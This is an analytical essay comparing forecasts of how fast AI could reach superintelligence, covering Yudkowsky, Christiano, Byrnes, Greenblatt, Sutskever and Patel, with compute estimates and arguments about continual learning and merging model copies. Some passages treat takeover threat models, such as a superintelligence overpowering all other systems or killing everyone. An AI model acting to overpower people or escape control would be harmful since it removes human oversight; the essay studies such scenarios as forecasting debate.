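Christiano says evolution makes steady progress on whatever it selects for, but other traits can change very fast along the way. Chimpanzees are nearly useless technologically because evolution wasn't selecting apes for usefulness, so they don't show that selection for usefulness fails until it produces humans. AI developers do aim at usefulness, so he expects AI's usefulness to improve much more evenly.

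Christiano adds that the jump from apes to people is stronger evidence for a special threshold in intelligence if his own explanation of the jump seemed unlikely to begin with. If his explanation had a prior probability p of being true, and it fully accounts for the jump, then the jump can multiply the odds in favour of a threshold by at most 1/p. Someone who initially gave the threshold a 20% chance and Christiano's explanation a 50% chance should end up no higher than 33% on the threshold. If they had given his explanation only a 10% chance, they could go as high as 71%.

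Yudkowsky finds this objection fairly far-fetched. He remarks that theories which explain away the few awkward cases on record often don't deserve high priors. He concedes that the growth of generality should look "at least somewhat different" when engineers are aiming for it. But he insists that, whatever evolution was optimising for, the result shows that a design that generalises very widely exists within a small step of a much less general one, since evolution came across it while optimising for ape life.

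He is right about this, but it shows only that the route evolution took has a steep place. Engineers may take another route, and so far they have. In 2021 he thought GPT-3 and the game-playing program MuZero were both less deeply general than a chimpanzee, but better than one at a wide variety of tasks. Evolution never made an animal like that. He himself said that current training methods had opened an "alternate avenue" to some abilities, and that they lean a bit more towards gradual progress than evolution did.

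Henrich's view is also a problem for Christiano's argument. If selection favoured the ability to learn from others for a million years, then evolution selected for something fairly close to technological ability after all, and the late and sudden arrival of technology is harder to dismiss as a side effect.

Christiano also expects designers to build general systems as soon as they can, even if the results are slow or expensive, so the first one should be weaker than a person. Yudkowsky called this very plausible but denied that it would give anyone years to prepare, because an exciting result would attract a hundred times more computing power. The new system might also start with skills that early humans lacked, such as writing code. The comparison with apes doesn't settle whether weak early versions would be useful for long enough to matter.

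They don't support a timetable either, although Yudkowsky draws one from them. People took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own mental tools to building AI, which is a very short time for evolution. He converts this to about a month, or possibly an hour, for an AI to go from mediocre to great at self-improvement. The month is roughly proportional, since 10,000 years is 0.2% of five million years of hominid evolution, and 0.2% of seventy years of AI research is about seven weeks. But there is no reason the proportion should carry over from natural selection to a laboratory, and 10,000 years, measured in ordinary time, is plenty of warning.

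Christiano tried, with little success, to get Yudkowsky to make a prediction that could fail before the end of the world. He asked whether it would be surprising if AI were a big deal in ten years but there were still no AGI. "Mildly but not too surprising," Yudkowsky said. Earlier in the chat he had said that he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex, OpenAI's early programming model, stagnated for five years or took a massive leap in two. The steady progress of language models since then hasn't refuted his view, but it doesn't support it much either, because the view allows for so many outcomes. He and Soares now accept that METR's measurements have followed a roughly exponential curve, but they reply that k rises smoothly too.

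### Does he think language models must be replaced?

Yudkowsky leaves open whether language models could reach superintelligence, although he expects a sudden change and has called today's systems shallow. *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, another page of the 2025 supplement, opens with "It isn't clear". He and Soares note that people used to say language models could think only in a single pass, and that the models now write long chains of reasoning and then review them. They discuss language models mainly because that is the approach currently working. If it stops working, they expect the field to find another.

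They also leave open what the threshold might require. It could be a model three or four times larger, or an entirely different architecture and a decade of science. They suggest that poor long-term memory and the lack of continual learning may be holding AI back, and that something will "click" once developers fix them. That would be a missing ingredient in the full sense, but they offer it as one of perhaps a dozen possibilities.

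As early as 2013, Yudkowsky listed three ways an intelligence explosion might start. Researchers might make a basic breakthrough, a population of self-modifying programs might begin to improve without levelling off, or someone rich might apply an unprecedented amount of computing power to algorithms "which don't entirely fail to scale". Someone who believes in language models today could accept the third.

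Yudkowsky came closest to saying that AI needs a new paradigm in 2021. He told Christiano that important inventions often begin as odd prototypes away from where most of the money is going, as the Wright brothers' aeroplane did while the world spent far more on other ways to travel. He expected something similar of AGI, and thought a trillion dollars of AI investment might all go to work slightly off the path to it. But he didn't rule out that AGI would come from an approach the industry had already taken. He could even imagine it coming from the most heavily funded work, though he found that a bit less likely.

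Yudkowsky thinks a threshold is probable but hasn't taken a firm position on whether language models can cross it. These are separate questions. LeCun thinks AI needs new ideas and expects gradual progress once it has them, while someone who is sure language models are enough could still expect an abrupt change in the next one.

Yudkowsky's best-known conclusion doesn't depend on either belief. He and Soares write that thresholds "don't matter all that much" to their claim that superintelligence would kill everyone, which requires only that AI keeps improving until it surpasses people. They care about thresholds because these affect how much warning people would get, and they give the example of hominids, who took millions of years to get halfway to the Moon and two days to go the rest of the way. Lawfare's review of their book lists what happens before the first superhuman system among the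 questions the book leaves open.

Byrnes is more specific than Yudkowsky about what is missing and relies less on the comparison with apes. *Foom & Doom 1* describes the classic Yudkowsky scenario, in which a small team's system improves itself to superintelligence within days, weeks or perhaps months. Byrnes expects a rise nearly as abrupt even without self-improvement. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists his essay *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* among critiques of Yudkowsky and Soares.

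## Byrnes: a brain-like algorithm and a takeoff of two years or less

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes describes the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, as about 100 million repeating units, each with six or so layers of nerve cells. One region ends up handling vision and another language, but he thinks all the regions begin nearly blank and run more or less the same learning algorithm. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do. If one of them were correct and complete, he argues, a programmer could use it to build a simulation that sees, talks and founds companies, but the simulations built so far are only toy models.

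He also points to the human genome, whose roughly three billion letters fit in less than a gigabyte and have to specify the liver and the skeleton as well as the brain. Whatever makes people intelligent therefore can't need a very long description. Little of it can be new, because humans and chimpanzees separated so recently. Byrnes infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has found yet, and that language models don't have it.

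Some readers of the essay disputed the claim about the cortex. One pointed to the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who thinks machine learning researchers have already worked out much of how the cortex works. Another, who has modelled the basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath the cortex, thinks the cortex does roughly what a language model does. If so, language models lack the structures beneath the cortex, and AGI would look like a language model with some extra pieces attached. Developers could add those pieces one at a time, which would make takeoff more gradual than Byrnes expects.

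Nobody knows how the cortex works, and Byrnes takes this as evidence that an important algorithm is still undiscovered. But for the same reason, nobody can yet rule out that the cortex works like something researchers already have. Even a new paradigm might be fairly similar to the old one. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning too.

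The genome sets only a loose limit, because a gigabyte can hold a lot of information. One commenter suggested that the brain might depend on twenty separate innovations, each hard to discover, and the genome could easily encode that many.

Simple ideas can also take a long time to find, as Byrnes says when he answers the objection that somebody would already have found such a valuable algorithm. He admits that late discoveries are rare where there is a lot of money to be made, but he gives examples, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also mentions the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose elegant framework for cause and effect cleared up decades of confusion. These examples support his answer to the objection more than they support his claim that the work will go quickly once the method looks promising, because the last simple idea could take as long to find as the first.

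### Byrnes's numbers

Byrnes puts figures on most of his forecast and presents them as guesses.

| Quantity | Byrnes's guess |
|---|---|
| Wait for the new paradigm, from mid-2025 | Probably 5 to 25 years |
| Research from clear relevance to superintelligence | 0 to 30 person-years |
| Calendar time from seeming irrelevance to superintelligence | 0 to 2 years |
| Hardware to train a human-level system | About one consumer gaming GPU |
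| Computation for that training | 1,000 times less than language models used in 2022 |

Byrnes thinks five years could be enough because language models went from nothing to GPT-4 between 2018 and 2023. In that time, companies had to build huge data centres and train a large workforce, which he thinks the new method won't require. Given the current state of research, he doubts it will take less than five years, but he doesn't rule it out.

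Thirty person-years is fifteen people working for two years. In *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which language models take over AI research, the same advance takes millions of person-years, more than 30,000 times as many.

Byrnes bases the hardware figures on his opinions about what the brain computes, which he doesn't defend in the essay. He says training on only one gaming GPU might take many months, so he expects researchers to use at least ten H100s and to get from a blank system to adult level in a couple of weeks. He assumes that a machine can learn more than 100 times as fast as a person. At exactly 100 times, twenty years of growing up would take about ten weeks, and finishing in two weeks would require a speed of about 500 times. Even ten-week runs would fit his forecast, because they would leave time for ten attempts in two years.

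A large error in the estimated computing cost would weaken the forecast more. Byrnes expects nobody to release the new AI before superintelligence, partly because cheap training means developers won't need early revenue to pay for chips. He also thinks engineers' time would be better spent improving the method than preparing a product. If training cost hundreds of millions of dollars, developers would probably have to show investors something useful along the way, and the world would get more warning.

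### Learning without anyone to copy

A language model's prediction of the next word becomes its output. Byrnes says nothing in biology learns this way. A child who hears a sentence has to work out how to move her tongue to say it, and if she doesn't understand it, she will probably say "huh?" instead of repeating it. Children who grow up without a grammatical language invent one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did. Byrnes is confident that a language model trained without any grammatical text would not invent one.

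He gave a larger version of the argument in his February 2026 interview with Liron Shapira. Over thousands of years, humans developed science, technology and a world economy without anyone giving them new training data. Byrnes doubts that millions of language models would do anything similar if they were sealed in a box for thousands of years with a virtual world to explore. They could keep new ideas in their working text, but that has limited room. Most of what they know is in their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and he thinks they have no good way to keep improving those by themselves.

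A commenter on the interview objected that people don't do this within one lifetime either. Each generation learns what it can and teaches the next. Similarly, a million copies of a model could each gather a week of experience, and the company could use the results to train a successor. Byrnes thinks this might work a little, but he expects the models would make mistakes, train on them and become more confident in them, and so get dumber over time. Another reader suggested checking the results against experiments and human reviewers before using them, which seems sensible, at least in fields where results are easy to check. AI companies can try this, and Byrnes expects to find out soon whether he is right.

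Language models now also learn by trial and reward. Byrnes told Shapira that this adds little, citing a paper which found that the answer a model gives after such training usually appears within a thousand tries by the same model before the training. Picking one answer out of a thousand takes about ten bits of information (2^10 is 1,024), while he thinks imitation provides hundreds or thousands of bits. He acknowledged that researchers outside the companies may not know the best current methods. Ten bits per problem could also matter a great deal on a long project. A model that needed a thousand tries at each of ten steps, and had to get all ten right in a row without feedback, would need about 10^30 tries.

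Byrnes expects most of the work to come before the new method looks relevant, mainly because the method doesn't learn by imitation. Language models got human knowledge from human text, so they became impressive early, and he thinks they will then struggle to go far beyond it. A method that can't copy has to learn to use language and do useful intellectual work on its own. Any obstacle Byrnes can imagine that would stop it from becoming superintelligent would also stop it from reaching that point. Once it can do such work, he expects it to need only more training and a trivial amount of research to become superintelligent.

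### Why he doesn't need recursive self-improvement

Byrnes thinks that if researchers built a system that learns as well as a person, they could get superintelligence without inventing a better algorithm. They could give the system more neurons, run it faster, make it more interested in ideas than in gossip and status, and copy it and merge what the copies learn. He told Liron Shapira that a million human-level AIs, running a hundred times faster than people and communicating telepathically, would already be "pretty crazy superintelligence".

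In the essay he imagines a million enhanced copies of the mathematician John von Neumann. If their training had never mentioned cryptocurrency, they might be unable to answer a question about it. But they could spend a day, which for them would be months or years, reading about it and trying out the code, and end up understanding it better than any human expert.

He also leaves out the work of adapting AI to each new job. Economists tend to assume that people will do this work, and those who expect language models to become AGI assume that AI will do it. Byrnes thinks nobody will have to, because he expects the new AI to learn as people do, and a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot by practising for a few hours. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who wrote the most detailed reply to the essay, answered that it makes little difference whether an AI learns on the job or other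 AIs design its training, provided the process is quick and cheap. Byrnes agreed, but doubted that the process would be quick and cheap. He would expect a company teaching a language model to run a restaurant to collect files from many successful restaurateurs or build a simulated restaurant, and for some jobs the right data doesn't exist.

*AI 2027* also describes the world changing within months, but its takeoff, unlike Byrnes's, depends on automated researchers and would be much slower without them.

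Byrnes differs from Yudkowsky over the order of events. Yudkowsky has long stressed that AI could be far better than people at AI research, because he thinks human brains and institutions are so inefficient. Byrnes thinks an AI that good at research would have a general competence that also applied to everything else, so the critical part of the takeoff would already be over. Such AIs could no doubt improve their own algorithms further, but he asks whether that would still matter.

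Byrnes expects language models to be useful research tools, much as search engines and programming libraries are, but doesn't think they will discover the new paradigm on their own. If they did, AI would have helped to improve AI, and the new method would arrive sooner, but this by itself wouldn't determine what happened afterwards.

### The bottleneck challenge

A gradualist can reply that developers could use size, speed and copying before AI reaches human level. If an early system is a bit less intelligent than a person, they could compensate by running it very fast or in thousands of copies. By the time AI thinks as well as a person, developers would already be using these advantages, so there would be no sudden gain left. Byrnes associates this kind of argument with Christiano.

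Byrnes answers that something must then be holding the early system back, and that gradualists should say what it is. They can argue that developers will already have used any given ingredient, but they can't argue this for every ingredient at once. He can't think of a bottleneck that would let the new method do impressive things clearly on the way to AGI, yet keep it short of superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of work.

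Greenblatt suggested that heavy computing needs could slow the takeoff. An early system might match top experts, and beat them at some tasks, but need a thousand times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime. Nobody could afford to make it much bigger or train many versions of it. Researchers might take years to bring the cost down, or companies might have to wait for more chips.

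This meets both of Byrnes's conditions. He thinks researchers will make the method efficient while it is still obscure, because nobody would start a year-long training run if a few months' work could make it much shorter. That is plausible for a researcher with ten chips, but a company with a large data centre might well run the inefficient version straight away to find out what it can do before a competitor does.

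Byrnes also expects help from what he calls a neuroscience overhang. Once people understand roughly how the brain works, they can draw on 100,000 existing papers for the details. Greenblatt thinks this could happen but probably won't, at least before AI can automate much of AI research. Someone would still have to work out which details matter, and the papers come from a field with conflicting theories of the cortex.

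The commenter who proposed twenty innovations suggested another bottleneck. Researchers might find a few of them, build an AGI that is extremely expensive or about as capable as an unskilled worker, and then take a long time to find the rest. Byrnes had argued earlier in the exchange that a system without the important parts wouldn't do anything that language models can't already do, so it wouldn't yet count as relevant. His argument answers the commenter only if an incomplete set of parts is nearly useless.

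Language models are the obvious precedent. Greenblatt says a 30-page guide could convey much of their simple core, yet it took years of research to bring them to their current level. Byrnes agrees that they passed the point of clear relevance some time ago, and they still aren't superintelligent. He can attribute this to imitation, and he argues in a note added in July 2026 that their long run of efficiency gains came from a dependence on data and computation that brain-like AI wouldn't share. If he is right, the precedent doesn't apply. But he then has no example of an AI method as general as the one he expects going quickly from relevance to superintelligence, and his best substitute is a program that plays board games.

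### AlphaZero and the human range

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned Go and other games by playing against itself, without studying human games. Byrnes says it takes a lot of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled player, and very little more to make it strongly superhuman. He expects the same of an AI that learns to understand the world.

Greenblatt tried to measure how much more. He used standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's abilities are spread. A player two standard deviations above the median is better than about 98% of players. He counted this as skilled, and put the best human at about 4.5, assuming between 100,000 and a million players. Strongly superhuman would be three further up, at 7.5. The program therefore has to climb 5.5 standard deviations. If each tenfold increase in computation adds r standard deviations, the total increase it needs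 is

M = 10^(5.5/r).

He estimated r from a training run of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor. Between hours 15 and 40, the program went from about the level of the thousandth-best human to slightly above the best. It gained about 1.9 standard deviations with a little under three times the computation, or roughly 4 for a tenfold increase. Comparisons within one training run can make progress look too fast, so he used a range of 2 to 4 for r. This gives an increase in computation of between 24 and 560 times, which he rounded to 30 to 300.

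For AI that matches top humans at research and other professions, Greenblatt (2025) estimated a lower rate in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, with "huge error bars". At that rate, the same improvement takes about 38,000 times as much computation. That multiple is probably a little high for ability alone, because each tenfold increase in his estimate also provides three times as many copies of the AI, each running 25% faster.

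His post for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also gives a growth rate for converting these multiples into time. He estimates that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, currently grows about fifteenfold a year.

| Standard deviations per tenfold increase | Where the rate comes from | Increase needed | Time at 15 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Top of a range based on brain size and IQ | 8 times | 9 months |
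| 4 | Top of the AlphaGo Zero range | 24 times | 1.2 years |
| 2 | Bottom of both ranges | 560 times | 2.3 years |
| 1.2 | Greenblatt's general guess | 38,000 times | 3.9 years |

Byrnes's limit of two years falls in the middle of the table, so the result depends on which rate applies. Greenblatt's guess relies heavily on evidence from language models. GPT-4 did about one standard deviation better than GPT-3.5 on exams, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. Someone who expects a brain-like method has some reason to prefer the figures from brains, although the link between brain size and IQ is a weak guide to the effect of making an engineered learning system ten times larger. Greenblatt says he can easily imagine the rate rising to between 4 and 6 once AI reaches human level, in which case he thinks AI could pass through the human range in months, or maybe weeks.

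The annual growth rate may not apply either. A method that started on ten chips could expand 560-fold to 5,600, which the largest AI companies already have, but if it already filled the largest data centre, further gains would have to wait for better algorithms or new construction. The AlphaZero comparison therefore can't establish a two-year takeoff without an assumption about how much hardware the first human-level system needs.

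These figures suggest that Byrnes's forecast of a takeoff within two years may depend on self-improvement, unless brain-like AI gains a lot from each increase in computation. Greenblatt's median guess is that effective compute would grow about a millionfold in the first year after AI fully automated AI research, enough to cover even the 38,000-fold increase. At the rate least favourable to Byrnes, that increase would take about four years without automated research and less than one with it.

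The longer history of Go also poses a problem for Byrnes. Programs that relied on human-written rules and records of human games took many years to move through the range of human skill before self-play took over. Byrnes responds by comparing language models to those older programs and the new paradigm to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt points out that language models would then take over a substantial part of human work first, and a new method using vast amounts of computing power would go on to beat the best people over a year or two. The final rise would still be sharp, but it would not happen in a basement, and the economy would already have changed.

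A program can also play millions of games of Go at almost no cost and always learn who won, but most work doesn't offer these advantages. Another commenter argued that in most other fields failed experiments are expensive and data is limited. In the interview, Byrnes gave mathematics as a counterexample, because people built almost all of it without feedback from the outside world. This is a good answer for mathematics, but someone developing a drug or running a company has to wait for results, however fast they think. Byrnes's account of the von Neumanns is therefore most convincing for subjects they could master by reading and trying out code.

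### The 2026 interview

Byrnes gave almost the same timetable in the interview with Liron Shapira. He expected the new method to go from almost unknown to radical superintelligence in "a year or two years or less than a year", but he distinguished this rapid transition more clearly from recursive self-improvement.

Byrnes was less definite about what comes before superintelligence. In the essay, he expected it to appear in a world not wildly different from that of 2025, where people took better and more widespread language models for granted. By February 2026, after admitting some surprise at what language models could do, he said he had no opinion on their near-term future. He would bet against AI taking over 80% of existing jobs within a few years, though not with much confidence. He also said he didn't know what taking over the world requires, and only leaned towards thinking that language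 models lack something essential for it.

Byrnes predicts that "catastrophe or utopia" will come before mass job loss. This fits his view that developers won't release the new AI before it becomes superintelligent. Shapira instead expects language models to cause a wave of unemployment while life otherwise carries on, followed a couple of years later by a sharp takeoff. Byrnes wouldn't agree with him that 10% or 20% unemployment would mean the end was near, because language models might take over jobs that involve little new thinking. Unemployment therefore tests Byrnes's forecast only if people can tell which kind of AI caused it. If new-paradigm AI did ordinary jobs for several years without becoming superintelligent, that would be strong evidence against his forecast.

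Shapira compared language models to aeroplanes and the next paradigm to a rocket. Byrnes liked the analogy, and added that someone who invents a heat tile for a rocket hasn't made aeroplanes any better and has nothing useful to sell. He worries that people dismiss research on new paradigms because it doesn't improve language models.

### If the climb has stages

Byrnes also considers the possibility that he is wrong about the human range. Even if AI of middling intelligence spread around the world for five years before superintelligence arrived, he thinks the superintelligence would still overwhelm everything that came before it, because it could take opportunities that the weaker systems couldn't identify. Adding a stage of genius-level AI, or several more stages, wouldn't change his mind, because he thinks at least one of the steps would be large enough for the AI that took it to overpower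 all the others.

This argument assumes that progress comes in a few large steps. If ability rises a little every month, and many groups improve together, no single step has to be decisive. Byrnes accepts that sufficiently gradual progress would change the outcome, but he finds progress that gradual implausible. His reasons are the same ones he gives for expecting a sharp takeoff, so the argument won't persuade someone who already rejects them.

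Greenblatt estimated a 3% chance of something close to the basement scenario, in which a small team with fewer than 32 H100s, or the equivalent, goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group builds powerful AI. He also thinks the huge investment in AI is about two-to-one evidence for a more gradual takeoff, because people who expected a gradual takeoff predicted the investment, while those who expected a sharp one made no particular prediction about it. That evidence should lower an 80% credence in a sharp takeoff to about 67%. Byrnes can say that the money went into a different paradigm. But if his forecast is compatible with any amount of spending on language models, the boom doesn't support it, and the people who predicted the boom should get some credit.

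Their timetables are closer than this suggests. Greenblatt expects takeoff to last between six months and a few years, depending on the starting point, with some chance of a decade. The lower part of that range falls within Byrnes's two years. They disagree more about what the world would see beforehand. Greenblatt expects a very large computing cluster to be automating big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU.

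## Sutskever and Patel: systems that learn on the job

Ilya Sutskever and Dwarkesh Patel expect the new AI to gain much of its power after release, by doing people's jobs and learning as it works, whereas Byrnes expects developers to keep it to themselves until it is superintelligent.

Sutskever helped create AlexNet, the image recognition program that set off the deep learning boom, and later GPT-3. He was OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024, when he left and co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI). Patel is a writer and interviewer who says he isn't an AI researcher, so his view of what language models lack deserves little weight as expert opinion. But he has explained the argument about learning on the job more fully than Sutskever, and he later changed his prediction while keeping his premise.

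### What Sutskever thinks is missing

In November 2025 Patel published an interview with Sutskever, titled *Ilya Sutskever*. Sutskever said that language models generalise "dramatically worse than people", meaning that they are worse at applying what they have learned to new situations. He imagined two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel guessed that the second would have the better career. Sutskever agreed, and said that the models are like the first student, only more so. He thinks this may explain why a model can pass very hard tests but, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second bug and then bring back the first.

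Sutskever thinks evolution may explain why people need less practice than AI systems at sight and movement, which our ancestors depended on for hundreds of millions of years. But people are also good at learning mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He infers that people probably have a better way of learning. The inference is reasonable, though mathematics could still draw on older abilities, such as a sense of space.

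Sutskever thinks people learn partly by using what AI researchers call a value function, a running estimate of how well things are going. A chess player who loses a piece knows she has made a mistake before the game ends. The simplest trial-and-reward training gives a language model a score only at the end, perhaps after many thousands of steps. Sutskever expects value functions to make this training more efficient, but thinks models could learn the same things more slowly without them. He has an idea about what more basic thing is missing, but wouldn't describe it because AI companies no longer discuss such ideas freely. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether it would arrive all at once or in parts.

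Sutskever guessed that a system able to learn as well as a person, and then become superhuman, was 5 to 20 years away, or between 2030 and 2045. He expected current methods to "go some distance and then peter out". The Decoder (2025) reports that he later clarified that scaling will keep bringing improvements, but "something important" will still be missing. Like Byrnes's similar revision, this makes the claim harder to test, especially because Sutskever didn't name a task that scaled-up models will fail.

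### Sending a learner to work

Sutskever thinks the term AGI misleads people by suggesting a system that can do every job on the day its developers finish it. By that standard a person isn't an AGI, because people start out knowing very little and learn as they go. He instead imagines a system like a superintelligent 15-year-old, a brilliant and eager student that would be released to learn a job such as programming or medicine by trial and error.

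Patel suggested two ways such a learner could become far more powerful. It might get good at AI research and recursively improve itself. Or its copies might take different jobs throughout the economy, and the developer might merge what they learned into one model. This model could do every job, an advantage people lack because they can't merge their minds. Patel said it would in effect be superintelligent even if nobody improved its learning algorithm again.

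When Patel asked whether he expected an intelligence explosion from this, Sutskever talked about economic growth. He thought very rapid growth was possible, but he couldn't say how rapid, because the world is large and different parts of it move at different speeds. He expected countries with friendlier rules to grow faster. The argument about pooling is mostly Patel's, since Sutskever committed himself only to the claim that wide deployment could have enormous economic effects.

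The two also disagreed about whether the first company to build the learner would keep its lead. Like LeCun, Sutskever expects competitors to catch up once they know that a new method works, even if they don't know how. He then expects companies to specialise. One might use a lot of computing power to become excellent at litigation, and the others would choose different fields to avoid repeating all that learning.

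Patel objected that the first company could put a copy of its learner in every job before any other company had one. Sutskever called this a valid argument but said his "strong intuition" was that events wouldn't go that way. His record gives that intuition some weight. However, the effort of repeating a competitor's learning protects whoever starts first, so it is a better reason to expect specialisation if several companies start at about the same time, which Sutskever thinks is the most likely case.

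### All at once or in stages

SSI had planned a "straight shot" at superintelligence, without selling weaker systems along the way. When Patel asked whether this was still the plan, Sutskever said "Maybe." He liked being able to focus on research without the compromises that market competition forces on companies. But the work might take a long time, and he thought people needed to see powerful AI because essays about it don't convey what it is like. He said that over the previous year he had come to think it more important to release AI incrementally and in advance, and that this might affect SSI's plans.

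Sutskever added that even a straight shot would involve a gradual release. That could mean letting a few customers at a time use a system that was already superintelligent, in which case a sharp takeoff would have happened before the release began. The public would get useful intermediate systems only if SSI released weaker versions first. He has moved towards doing that but hasn't promised it.

His public statements in 2026 haven't settled the question. In July, Nvidia announced an investment in SSI after getting what Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026) describes as rare access to SSI's secret research. The deal gives SSI access to Nvidia's new Vera Rubin computing platform, which should increase its capacity to train AI tenfold. Sutskever said that he had research worth scaling. The previous November, he had talked about having enough computing power to prove his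 ideas, so he seems to think at least one of them has held up in testing. By July, SSI had existed for two years without a product or a public demonstration.

In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that SSI might soon launch a model. The newspaper's Hebrew edition gave the source as Gavin Baker, an SSI investor, who said the company's first language model would come out by the end of the month. Globes also reported that experts believed the model updates its own weights as it reads, which would be a form of continual learning. Sutskever said nothing. In October, Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* still described SSI by its website's promise of "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". Globes reported that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards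 a product, the kind of pressure he had hoped to avoid.

### How Patel changed his prediction

Patel's complaint about language models comes from using them. By June 2025 he had spent more than a hundred hours trying to build tools for his podcast, including one to tidy transcripts and another to find good clips. He rated the models 5 out of 10 at these jobs, and they didn't improve with practice as a new employee would. In an essay that month, he compared working with them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and writing instructions for the next one, who has to play from those alone.

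Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. He expected "a huge discontinuity in the value of the models" once researchers solved continual learning. Copies of a model would pool what they learned, and the system might in effect become superintelligent quite rapidly.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel expected researchers to solve continual learning gradually. He compared it to in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. GPT-3 showed how powerful this could be, but researchers are still improving it years later. Patel thought AI companies would probably release something they called continual learning in 2026, and that reaching the human level might take another 5 to 10 years. He no longer expected the first company with a working method to get far ahead of the others.

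This was only a partial change. The June essay already predicted a "broken early version" and plenty of warning, because companies have reasons to release new methods quickly. The December essay still predicts billions of humanlike AIs that can merge what they learn, within a decade or two. The dates barely moved, since 5 to 10 years after a 2026 release is 2031 to 2036. The essays differ on the role of early versions. The June essay treated them as a warning that a jump was coming, while the December essay expects companies to solve the problem through them, with competitors copying each improvement before the next one arrives.

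Patel still believes that language models lack continual learning, but his reasons don't depend on that. He thinks people will be able to work out how a new feature works by using it. He also points out that companies expected other advantages to compound, such as having more users or generating their own training data, yet competition has only become fiercer. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, a longer version of the essay, he adds that each extra copy will teach the system less. The first thousand AI consultants might each learn a great deal, but the millionth is unlikely to find something important that the others missed.

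The argument about copying is the weakest of these. Sutskever thinks a released product would show only that a new method exists, and he is keeping his own idea secret. Past competition isn't a very close comparison either. Companies have had to turn users' conversations into training data and build a new model from them, whereas a system that learned on the job would gain skill directly from use.

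Ryan Greenblatt, Byrnes's critic, gave Patel better support for a gradual view in a comment on the June essay. He thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. AI can do this too, but it is worse at judging its own work and learns less from each attempt. Both weaknesses are matters of degree and are shrinking. Continual learning should improve step by step if it amounts to fixing them. But if it needs an undiscovered principle, as Sutskever believes, the history of in-context learning is a poor guide.

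Those steps could still come quickly. According to a commenter who had worked on *AI 2027*, developers in its scenario retrain a model on its experience every week and then every day. They have a crude method in early 2027 and a much better one by the middle of the year, because by then AI is speeding up the research.

### What 10,000 copies could learn in a month

In pooling, a developer would send out many copies of one model, each to do a different job and learn from it. The developer would then combine their lessons in a central model and send out new copies, each starting with what the whole group had learned. Beren Millidge suggested to Patel that the developer could combine the lessons by distillation, which means training one model to reproduce what others can do.

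Suppose 10,000 copies each gain one month of experience. If the developer can merge all of it, the central model gains about 833 years of experience in a single month.

The total is lower if the copies learn the same things. Let s be the share of each copy's month that is identical for everyone. The central model needs that share only once, so it gains

s + 10,000 × (1 − s) months.

Interference, in which new lessons damage old ones, instead limits how much the central model can retain. Suppose the developer adds the copies' lessons one after another, and each addition erases a fraction d of everything already stored. The central model can then never hold more than 1/d months of new experience, however many copies there are.

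| Illustrative case | Experience the central model gains |
|---|---|
| Everything merges | 833 years |
| Half of each month is the same for every copy | 417 years |
| 99% of each month is the same for every copy | 8.4 years |
| Each addition erases 0.1% of what came before | 83 years |
| Each addition erases 1% of what came before | 8.3 years |

Even the smallest total is about 100 times what one person gains in a month. With a million copies, the two rows with about eight years would differ, as the total would rise back to 833 years with 99% overlap but stay at 8.3 with 1% interference. Patel himself guesses that the gains might follow a power law. If they grew with the square root of the number of copies, 10,000 copies would gain 100 months and a million would gain only 1,000.

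These totals also overstate the depth of the experience. Ten thousand people in their first month at work don't have the experience of one person with a long career, because none of them has seen a five-year project through. Frequent merging would help, since each new copy would start with more knowledge, but the project would still take five years.

### If merging, adoption or early learning disappoints

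The Hebrew Globes report notes that earlier attempts to make models learn while in use led to uncontrolled loss of information or safety limits. If individual copies can learn but merging never works, a developer would have many specialists. It could still copy its best AI tax accountant for every customer, which would change the labour market enormously. But no single system would know every job, and the result would look more like Sutskever's specialised companies than one superintelligence.

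Even if merging works, it could make the copies too similar. Sutskever said he expected diminishing returns from copies of himself, because research benefits from people who think differently. Copies in different jobs would become less alike, but each merge would make them more alike again.

Patel's mechanism also depends on employers hiring the copies. He thinks they will do so quickly, because this kind of AI would be easier to hire than a person. It could read all of a company's messages and documents in minutes, and an employer could order another copy of an AI worker that had already done well.

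Some firms are slow to adopt even tools that work. In *AI #193*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Ryan Petersen, head of the freight company Flexport, who says a large European logistics company told him it couldn't use AI because of German works councils, which represent employees. Dean Ball of OpenAI says he occasionally meets Fortune 100 companies that don't use coding agents. These are anecdotes, but coding is the one field Patel exempts from his complaint that AI provides little value, so missing abilities are a poor explanation for why those companies don't use coding agents. Patel could reply that current tools still need a lot of help from the employer, and that a system that really learned on the job wouldn't.

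Slow adoption would slow the AI's improvement as well as its economic effects, because copies without jobs have nothing to learn from. A government could therefore slow this kind of takeoff by restricting where AI may work, though a developer might get around the restriction by using copies inside its own company or in simulated workplaces. The restriction would do little to slow the AI Byrnes expects.

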